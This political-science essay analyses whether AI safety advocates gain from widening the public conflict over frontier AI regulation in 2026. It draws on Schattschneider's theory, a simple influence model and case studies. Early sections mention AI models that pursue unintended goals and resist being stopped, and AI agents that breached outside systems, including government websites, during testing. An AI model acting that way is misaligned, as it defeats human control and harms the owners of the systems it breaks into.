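# Whether AI safety advocates gain or lose from widening public conflict over frontier AI

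## What the question asks and who is involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the dispute over how to regulate these systems reached American voters on a large scale. In the November 3 midterm elections, the main political fund of the investors and executives who favor light regulation lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The same day, voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). But Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI by December 4, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious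 bills, all still proposals.

Safety advocates are the people and groups who seek binding rules against catastrophic harm from frontier AI, whatever else they disagree on. They could not easily tell what the month's events meant for them. Their best-known opponents had done badly, and voters had shown that they would act against part of the AI industry. But the ballot measures dealt with land, water and electricity, and the rules that safety advocates want existed only as drafts. In cases like this, political scientists ask who benefits when a conflict widens to include people or groups who previously had no part in it.

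### The harms and the rules

The word "safety" has several meanings in this dispute. According to *AI Factions*, the September 2026 edition of Gage's guide, safety advocates use it to mean reducing the risk of human extinction, AI ethics researchers to mean preventing bias and discrimination, and President Trump's populist supporters to mean protecting children. Many technology investors see it as cover for large companies trying to capture their regulators.

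Safety advocates worry mainly about harms too large to repair. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into essential computer networks. A model that acts on its own could also pursue goals its developers did not intend, and resist attempts to stop it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the White House task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a study in October 2026 of similar risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Advocates also worry that companies will hand AI research to AI systems, so that each generation builds the next faster than people can check it.

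Some of this is forecast, and some has small precedents. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had breached outside computer systems, including government websites, during testing (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The breaches were far from a catastrophe, but they gave the people issuing warnings a concrete example to cite.

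The mildest rule safety advocates ask for would require a company to publish a safety plan stating which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Outside testing goes further by having people who do not work for the developer examine the model, ideally before its release. Incident reporting requires a company to tell the government when a system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Some advocates want a pause, in which companies would temporarily stop training more capable models.

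The three bills of December 2026 combine these ideas in different proportions. All of them would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal testing center limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three, but thought its main weakness was that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

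In September, first Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to develop AI more slowly, and OpenAI also put the training of its strongest models on hold. These steps were voluntary, but safety advocates want requirements that a company cannot drop when a competitor catches up.

Much of the legislative fight is over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal bill that contains safety rules can still be a loss for safety advocates if it overrides stronger state rules. Trahan's earlier draft, written with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty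 of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift.

### The groups

The dispute has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR listeners, described a range of competing voices rather than two sides, and Gage counts six factions. The companies that build frontier AI are themselves divided, which is easiest to see in election money.

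Much of that money moves through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network focused on AI, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network's backers argue that regulation protects established companies from newcomers and helps China.

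Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI to build frontier models, has funded the opposite agenda. It gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network of super PACs supports candidates in both parties who favor stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave directly to the super PACs. OpenAI is also divided internally. In September, Gage listed an OpenAI employee as the largest single donor to Guardrails Alliance, a committee that attacks candidates backed by the AI industry. Meta, which owns Facebook, has built a separate pro-industry network with more than $110 million.

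The labels "pro-industry" and "pro-safety" therefore describe what a committee wants from government and are a poor guide to where its money comes from. Gage estimated in September that less than 2% of the pro-safety total came from outside the industry.

Anthropic sells frontier models and is also the main funder of campaigns to regulate them, which puts safety advocates in an odd position. Some consider the company hypocritical, while others consider it their best hope. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the nonprofit he founded, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want development shut down altogether. Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving are among the more accommodating safety advocates.

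Many of the people who have joined the dispute have a main concern other than AI safety. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, both labor unions, help fund Guardrails Alliance. Unionized screen actors and writers are fighting over consent and payment for the use of their work in AI training, while the building trades unions want the construction jobs that data centers bring. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, has not brought these unions to a common position. Child-safety groups agree that companies should answer for harm to minors but disagree about the remedy. Fairplay and its allies want a duty of care and age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that age checks would put an identity checkpoint on the internet.

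Opponents of data centers are probably the most numerous of the newcomers. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) listed their concerns as electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) added pollution and noted that Black environmental organizers had been waging this fight for years. Gage's "AI populists" try to connect such grievances to a larger argument about who holds power over the technology. Some of them see a moratorium on data centers as their best leverage, while others think it is the wrong fight.

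Officials do not divide neatly into two sides either. Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary accord on model safety with AI executives on September 29. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. But *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a Republican committee chair, Brett Guthrie, endorsed a "kill switch" in October for models that go rogue. The Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

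Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but it is unclear what they will do about AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. State governments may act sooner. Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and eight state attorneys general have sued the company over alleged harm to minors.

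### The rule and its four premises

The best-known answer to who benefits from widening a conflict comes from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*. His rule is that the weaker side in a dispute gains by drawing in more people. The weaker side here is the one that would lose if those already taking part settled the matter among themselves.

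Applied to frontier AI, the rule seems to imply that safety advocates should take their case to the widest possible audience. This is good advice only if four things are true.

1. Safety advocates are the weaker side. In September Gage wrote that they held no power in the Trump White House, where technology investors had both money and access. Yet her November figures put spending by safety and populist super PACs at $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from the investors' side. A group can be weak in the White House and strong in a congressional primary.

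2. Newcomers to the dispute side with safety advocates. A parent worried about chatbots may support outside testing of models, or may have no view on it. An electrician who joins in to defend a data center project also widens the conflict, and does so on the other side.

3. Newcomers outweigh money. Agreement alone will not achieve this, because people hold many opinions that never affect their votes. What matters is salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think about it. In an NBC exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. That is high salience, but the question joined two subjects, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction could give the same answer. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with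 helping Democrats to win, whereas Gage warned that in a year of large Democratic gains it is hard to separate the effect of AI spending from the general swing.

4. The outcome is what safety advocates wanted. A wide conflict might end in a testing law, a local building ban, a voluntary accord or nothing at all. The rule predicts which side gets stronger as people join, and leaves open what the enlarged side will ask for.

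### Three meanings of "gain"

People who argue about whether AI safety advocates are gaining often mean different things by "gaining." It can mean having influence, as when officials consult the advocates, candidates adopt their language, and opponents have to answer them. It can also mean winning a particular fight, such as passing a bill or defeating a candidate. Most advocates say their ultimate goal is lower risk, meaning a smaller chance that frontier AI causes a catastrophe.

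AI safety advocates can lose an election without clearly losing ground on the issue. In June 2026, for example, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress even though pro-safety committees had put more than $20 million behind him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The gap between influence and lower risk is wider. In November, Bonatesta reported, voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved a measure that requires a public vote on any development that would take up over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or use over half a million gallons of water a day. If a safety group had campaigned for the measure alongside residents, it would have won and gained influence with the city council. But a company that wanted to train a dangerous model could still build in another county, train the model there and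 release it without an outside test. If enough places adopted such limits, a shortage of computing power might slow development everywhere, which could reduce the risk. One city's vote would not. Because the measure's limits cover only land, power and water, they would also apply equally to a data center that trains frontier models and one that stores family photographs.

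## Why widening a conflict usually helps the weaker side, and when it does not

### Schattschneider's reasoning

Schattschneider developed his rule in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), reasoning from an ordinary fight. A few people fight while a crowd perhaps a hundred times larger gathers around them. If even a small part of the crowd joins in, it can decide who wins.

Schattschneider thought that an audience was never really neutral, because the excitement of a fight spreads to the people watching. He also thought it extremely unlikely that both sides would gain equally as a conflict doubled or quadrupled in size. A forecast that compares only the original fighters therefore leaves out most of the people who may decide the result.

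The side that expects to lose a conflict has little to protect, so it calls for outside help, while the side that expects to win wants others to stay out. Schattschneider's example was a dispute between businesses, in which the losing firms ask the government to step in and the dominant firms resist.

In his 1957 address, Schattschneider called these tendencies the "socialization" and "privatization" of conflict. People who want to keep a dispute small appeal to privacy, free enterprise or local control, while those who want to enlarge it appeal to equality, justice or free speech. He thought the most effective way to limit a conflict was to keep it out of the public domain, so that no public authority could take part in resolving it. Slow procedures widen conflict because they give opponents time to raise an alarm, as when a bill must pass two chambers.

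Moving a dispute to a higher level of government also widens its potential audience, by 3,500 times if it goes from a village of 1,000 people to a state of 3.5 million. Preemption of state AI laws does not fit this part of the argument well, because the pro-industry side is the one trying to move the dispute to the national level. This may be because a large population does not guarantee many participants. People can now join the dispute in fifty state legislatures, while a federal law overriding them all would leave only Congress.

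The weaker side benefits because the existing balance is so bad for it that almost any change is an improvement. This holds even if the crowd does not sympathize with the weaker side.

### The arithmetic

A small model makes this easier to see. Suppose the weaker side holds 20 units of influence and the stronger side holds 80. A unit can stand for anything that counts toward the decision, such as votes, money or access to officials. Newcomers then bring another 200 units, and a share *p* of those units goes to the weaker side. Its new share of all influence is:

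(20 + 200*p*) / 300

The weaker side started with 20%, so it gains whenever *p* is above 0.2, that is, whenever the newcomers are friendlier to it than the original participants were. If the newcomers split evenly, the weaker side's share would double to 40%.

But a 40% share still loses a majority vote. To win, the weaker side needs more than 150 of the 300 units, which requires *p* to be above 0.65. If *p* is between 0.2 and 0.65, the weaker side's share grows but stays below half.

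Now suppose the side trying to widen the conflict starts with 60 units against 40. Its share falls whenever *p* is below 0.6. If the newcomers split evenly, its share drops from 60% to about 53%, and if *p* is below 0.45, it loses its majority. A group that wrongly believes it is the weaker side can therefore recruit newcomers and end up worse off. Whether safety advocates are the weaker side has depended on the year and on who was deciding.

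The stronger side can also respond by adding money. If it adds 50 units to its original 80, the total rises to 350 and the weaker side needs *p* above 0.775 for a majority. If it adds 140 units, the weaker side can only tie, even if every newcomer joins it.

As more newcomers join, the weaker side needs a smaller share of them to reach a majority. That share falls to 0.53 with 1,000 units of newcomers, and to 0.503 when the newcomers are a hundred times the size of the original group.

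| Starting position | Newcomers | Money added by the other side | *p* needed to gain share | *p* needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 80 | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 60 against 40 | 200 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 20 against 80 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 20 against 80 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

In the model, money only adds weight to one side. In a real campaign, money also buys advertising, which can lower *p*. When it does, a very large crowd offers less protection than the table suggests, because the advertisements can reach everyone in it.

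The model's more serious omission is that newcomers bring their own aims. It places everyone on a single line between two sides, so opponents of data centers and supporters of model testing count as one group. Schattschneider warned in *The Semisovereign People* that expansion could have results "extremely distasteful to the original participants." His example was the Democratic Party, which grew so quickly after 1932 that its old organizations came into conflict with the newcomers.

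He had also argued in 1957 that the greatest danger to any cause was a bigger, unrelated conflict that drew the public's attention away. Safety advocates run some risk of creating such a conflict when they invite in people with a more immediate grievance.

### What happens to business power when people are watching

Most research that bears on the rule concerns organized business, which tends to start as the stronger side when few people are paying attention.

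Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated corporate control, including hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers. The rules differed, but in each country they followed the preferences of business leaders more than those of elected officials or mass political parties, according to the summary in *Quiet politics* (2011). Culpepper argued that because voters rarely cared about the subject, politicians had little reason to master it and deferred to managers, who knew it well and lobbied skillfully. He thought this deference and lobbying capacity mattered more than campaign donations.

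Culpepper called this "quiet politics" and contrasted it with the "noisy" politics of executive pay, which voters do notice. He argued more generally that business loses power as an issue becomes more salient. His detailed histories make the mechanism believable, but they cover only four countries and one main policy area, so they cannot establish how often this happens. A decade later, in *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, he judged that quiet politics was still "alive and well" despite the rise of populism.

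His account suggests a reason for safety advocates to want public attention. Testing frontier models is at least as technical as takeover law, and the companies know far more about their models than legislators do. If nobody else is watching, legislators will probably defer to the companies.

Smith's *American Business and Political Power* provides broader evidence from American lawmaking since the Second World War. According to American Affairs, Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's best-known business lobby, had taken a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Smith argued that the issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media coverage, so voters learn about them and politicians have to consider the next election.

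This finding is less encouraging to opponents of business than it first appears, because attention shifted power toward public opinion, which was sometimes on the Chamber's side. In the model, a noisy issue brings in more newcomers, but we can't infer *p* from the noise. Smith's finding also concerns business acting as a bloc, which the frontier AI companies have not done. Anthropic's spending on campaigns for regulation looks more like Schattschneider's case of a minority within an industry appealing to public authority.

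Culpepper and Smith both chose subjects in which business had an obvious stake. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues used a more representative sample. They selected registered lobbying organizations at random, weighted toward the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They identified 214 sides on these issues, interviewed more than 300 people, and followed each issue for about four years.

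Money was a poor predictor of who won. The side with more resources got its way on 45% to 56% of issues, depending on the measure of resources, which is close to chance. One reason was that when one side committed a lot of money and many allies to a fight, its opponents usually did the same, so the totals were roughly even. Rich and poor groups also often worked on the same side.

Baumgartner and colleagues found only 19 issues on which one side had a large advantage in resources. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of these and won six times. Challengers had it on the other twelve and got a change on five. Unmatched money therefore seems to help, especially in preventing change. *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014) also cautions that a small top tier of interest groups may shape policy even when total spending on the two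 sides cancels out.

The study's results on public attention are harder to interpret. Policy changed on 21 of the 64 issues with low or moderate salience, and on 19 of the 34 with high or very high salience. This fits Schattschneider's argument, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues also noted that causation could run the other way, since reporters and officials pay more attention when a change is likely. And they measured whether policy changed, whereas Culpepper and Smith asked whether business got what it wanted. When a salient fight ends with no change, business may have won or lost.

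Individual cases in the study show that the outcome depends heavily on who joins the conflict. In the late 1990s, Congress came close to permanently banning taxes on internet sales. Then traditional retailers joined the dispute, along with state and county governments that stood to lose revenue, and Congress passed only a temporary moratorium. The newcomers were organizations rather than a mass public, and had a direct financial interest in the result.

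Business, by contrast, won the debate over permanent normal trade relations with China. Labor unions, environmentalists and human rights groups fought the proposal in public, and the Democratic vote-counting operation in the House worked for them. But business had the support of President Clinton, three former presidents and the Republicans in both chambers. The issue was among the most visible in the sample, so visibility alone did not defeat business.

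Presidents mattered more than almost anyone else. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that a typical side defending existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. The model counts every newcomer equally, so it does not capture differences of this size. A campaign that persuades a million people but antagonizes the White House may lose more than it gains.

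The defeat of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, or ACTA, comes closest to the pattern that safety advocates hope for. The treaty set stricter international standards for enforcing intellectual property rights. *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, by Dür and Mateo, recounts that the European Union and 31 countries signed it in 2011 and 2012, and that many large business associations supported it. A few citizen groups with little money nevertheless stopped the EU from ratifying it. Dür and Mateo (2014) found this puzzling, because groups with so few resources should have struggled even to be heard.

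Protest gave the groups much of what they lacked. In Poland, demonstrations spread across the country between January 20 and February 24, 2012, and hundreds of thousands of people joined anti-ACTA groups on social networks, according to Open Society Foundations' *ACTA, European Realpolitik, and Polish Society*. Crespy and Parks found in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU* that digital rights organizations had also worked with the treaty's opponents inside the European Parliament to build coalitions against it, and that the protests then allowed them to go further.

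ACTA is a single case, and researchers studied it partly because its outcome was surprising, so we cannot infer from it how often such campaigns succeed. The campaigners also only had to block an agreement, which is generally easier than passing a law.

### A loud public vote that the companies won

California's Proposition 22 is a counterexample. In September 2019 the state enacted Assembly Bill 5, which made it much harder for companies to classify workers as independent contractors, who are not entitled to the minimum wage, overtime and unemployment insurance that employees get. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and two other app companies responded with a ballot measure that would keep their drivers as contractors and give them a smaller set of benefits. Supporters raised $205.4 million, a record for a California initiative, while the opposition, led by labor unions, raised $18.9 million. The measure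 won with 58.6% of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*.

The result looks like a failure of Schattschneider's rule. Labor had far less money, the conflict became enormous, and labor lost.

But by the time Californians voted, labor was winning everywhere else. The legislature and governor had enacted the bill without the exemption the companies wanted. In August 2020 a court ruled that Uber and Lyft were breaking the law, and in October an appeals court gave them 30 days to comply unless Proposition 22 passed. Although the companies were much richer, they were the weaker side in the sense that matters for the rule, because they would have lost if the people already involved had settled the matter. They did what Schattschneider expected a losing side to do and took the dispute to 17 million voters.

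Widening the conflict did not help labor because labor was not the weaker side. The unions had a favorable law and favorable rulings, which a wider conflict could only put at risk. They could not keep the conflict from widening, because the companies could put the question on the ballot without their consent.

That explains why the companies wanted a vote, but not why they won it. Six weeks before the election, only 39% of likely voters supported the measure and 25% were undecided, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020). If nobody who had already decided changed sides, nearly four in five of the undecided must have voted yes, although undecided voters usually vote no on California ballot measures.

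Mark DiCamillo, who ran the main polls, attributed much of the result to the fact that a yes vote, unusually, kept things as they were. Drivers were still working as contractors, so a no vote threatened disruption. The companies reinforced this by warning that they might leave the state, raise prices or cut jobs.

The companies also took over the other side's argument. While the unions campaigned for better pay and protection, the companies advertised "historic" new benefits that were weaker than what state law gave employees. In preliminary results from a survey of 23,500 people who had voted by mail, 40% of yes voters said their vote was ensuring drivers a livable wage. Nicole Moore, who organized drivers against the measure, said people kept congratulating her on its passage. She thought most Californians would have agreed that drivers deserved a minimum wage, but that was not the question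 on the ballot.

In his 1957 address, Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power." Voters who sympathize with one side can still vote for the other if that other side wrote the question.

Many of the newcomers also had their own interests. People who used the apps wanted cheap rides and deliveries. Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, called the resulting advantage "platform power". They argued that policymakers defer to companies through which large numbers of people get goods, services or information in a way they do not defer to other companies. In an interview for Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen discussed how such companies gain political power by mobilizing their users. Uber and Lyft sent messages about the measure directly to customers and drivers through their own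 apps.

The $205 million clearly helped, but it is difficult to say how much, because the wording of the question and the loyalty of customers helped too. San Francisco provides a partial check, since 60% of voters there voted no even though the companies saturated television and digital advertising. Jason McDaniel, a political scientist in the city, told the Los Angeles Times that the tech companies behind the measure were unpopular there and that voters treated it as a referendum on them. Advertising seems to have worked best on people who did not already have a firm opinion.

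### When the rule holds

Before widening a conflict, a side should ask who will decide it if nobody else joins. If that is a committee, agency or court about to rule in its favor, the side should keep the conflict small. The better choice can change from one month to the next and differ between two parts of the same dispute. For example, safety advocates might reasonably want to negotiate quietly over the details of a state testing law but have a public fight over a federal bill that would override it.

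A side that would otherwise lose gains from newcomers who are friendlier to it than the present decision-makers, which is a low bar. To win, it usually needs about half of the newcomers or more, depending on how many join and how much its opponents add. Those newcomers must still support the actual proposal after the other side has advertised against it. Proposition 22 is a reason to distrust early polls that measure only general sympathy. It is also a reason to look at what people stand to lose, because companies that sell chatbots to the public can appeal to their customers much as Uber did.

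Newcomers also need a way to affect the decision. The Polish protesters had a parliament that could refuse to ratify a treaty, and they had allies already working inside it. Public anger may fade before anyone in power has to respond if there is no vote, bill or election for it to influence.

Finally, the enlarged side has to agree on what to ask for. This was easy in the campaign against ACTA, because everyone who joined wanted the treaty rejected, whatever their reasons. Safety advocates are asking people to agree on a regulator, a set of tests and a power to block releases, and a large coalition can break up over any of these.

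## Whether safety advocates were insiders in 2023 and outsiders by 2025

Under Schattschneider's rule, widening a conflict helps only the weaker side, so whether safety advocates would gain from it depends on their standing with the officials who would decide if the public stayed out. They had less influence in Washington in 2023, under President Biden, than the usual account claims, but that account is roughly right that they lost it when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

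An insider is someone whom officials consult before a decision and who can shape its text, while an outsider has to apply pressure from outside the process. Four tests help distinguish the two.

1. Consultation: do officials ask for the advocates' views before they decide?
2. Text: do the advocates' proposals appear in official documents?
3. Posts: do people from the advocates' own circle hold government jobs?
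4. Blocking: can the advocates stop a decision they oppose?

Officials give up very little by meeting with a group, so consultation is weak evidence of influence. A group can have meetings, favorable wording and well-placed friends and still be the weaker side. The power to block decisions is the strongest evidence, because a group that can stop a bad decision need not fear a settlement among the existing participants.

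For the federal executive branch, the answers at three dates are roughly these:

| Test | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Frequent | Little sign of it | Promised, while companies get it |
| Text | Testing and reporting | Research and evaluation, as security | Testing, audits and incident reports, mostly voluntary |
| Posts | Some | Fewer | One appointment, quickly withdrawn |
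| Blocking | No | No | No |

### Access in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but none did. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no policy proposal, which is probably why so many people could sign it. It also let officials mention extinction without embarrassment.

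In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House to have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders and with attention to biological and cyber risks, and to protect the models from theft. From September to December, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums." One was about "doomsday scenarios," and its guests included Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Advocates clearly passed the consultation test, since even a group that wants frontier development shut down was included.

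On November 1 and 2, 2023, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The UK's new AI Safety Institute grew out of a task force led by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called that spring for slowing the race to "God-like AI." The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the American institute appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He was a well-known researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend).

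Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, came closest to a binding rule. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. Developers had to report to the government on any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. The report had to cover their training plans, how they protected the finished model, and the results of their safety tests.

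A leading chip of that period could do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. Ten thousand such chips could therefore do 4 × 10^18 a second, and would reach the threshold in:

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

No model on the market was known to have used that much. The order was written for the next generation of models, which suited safety advocates because those were the models they worried about.

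In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues on how to define the models that need rules, suggested 10^26 operations as one possible threshold. The order used the same number, though that does not prove its drafters took it from the paper. Politico reported in December that researchers at the think tank RAND had helped write the order's reporting requirements. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work.

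Politico had also reported in October that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies and paying them with Open Philanthropy money. Some worked for senators who were drafting AI legislation. Critics feared that the fellows were steering Congress toward speculative dangers and away from present ones. The reporting showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it is much harder to show that a senator with a different aide would have written a different bill.

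According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, advocates had chosen to talk mostly to researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. They feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, *Superintelligence*, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

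### What the access was worth

One objection is that the companies were the real insiders. Schumer's first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates, though labor and civil rights leaders came too. Only companies signed the July commitments, so they could refuse any wording they disliked. More than a hundred organizations complained that the Bletchley summit was a closed event dominated by big technology firms.

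The objection is right about the companies, but it overstates how separate the two groups were. Some people who helped Anderljung write about the threshold worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the most worried researchers worked at the companies they were worried about. In a survey of safety experts that Transformer cites, the researcher Daniel Filan compared this to the three largest oil companies all having founders who were alarmed about climate change. An official who invited Anthropic to a meeting in 2023 could reasonably have seen it as both a company and an advocate.

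A more damaging objection is that advocates got few results. Congress passed no law. The bipartisan group behind the Senate forums produced a "roadmap" in May 2024 that was firm about research spending but vague about safety rules. The US institute could test a model only if the developer agreed. Even Biden's order required reports without giving anyone the power to act on them, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and released the model the next day. By the four tests, advocates had consultation, text and some posts, but never the power to block.

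We also can't be sure how much difference the advocates' access made. ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, and officials had their own reasons to worry. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

The access also depended on one administration. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and a new commerce secretary can rename and repurpose an institute that no statute established. Another Democratic administration might not have restored the old arrangement either. Many AI safety advocates come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation and that shares donors and conferences with the safety field. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people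 on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil."

### What was left in 2025

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. On February 11, at the Paris summit, a successor to the one at Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, had left the week before.

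In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* described the change as a turn from "safety" toward "innovation." Britain had renamed its institute in February, replacing "safety" with "security," but kept it well funded.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is harder to classify. Most of its recommendations were meant to speed up the industry, through faster permits for data centers, more exports and fewer rules. But it also included measures that safety advocates had wanted for years. It recommended research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on keeping models under control. It also recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, and that orders for synthetic DNA be screened so that a customer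 could not easily buy the ingredients of a pathogen.

The plan's text was therefore a partial success for safety advocates in a year when they had lost almost everything else. These items seem to have survived because officials could describe them as national security. That description was useful, but it left out risks that fit it badly, such as a company handing its own research to systems it cannot check. The plan also imposed no binding safety duties on frontier developers.

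Safety advocates still had access to state legislators in Sacramento and Albany in 2025, so they were not outsiders everywhere. In July, a coalition much broader than the safety advocates persuaded the Senate to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In September, California enacted a transparency law for frontier developers, a year after its governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

### Safety policy returns in 2026

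In 2026 the Trump administration started to do some of what safety advocates had asked for, and it did most of it without them.

The clearest evidence on government posts came in April. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department was moving in a different direction. Straight Arrow News reported that Burns lost the job after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

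On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could ask whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model." The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

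Biden's order set a public threshold of 10^26 operations, which safety advocates or anyone else could argue was too high or too low. Under the 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count, so outsiders can't see the criteria they would need to challenge. The tests measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

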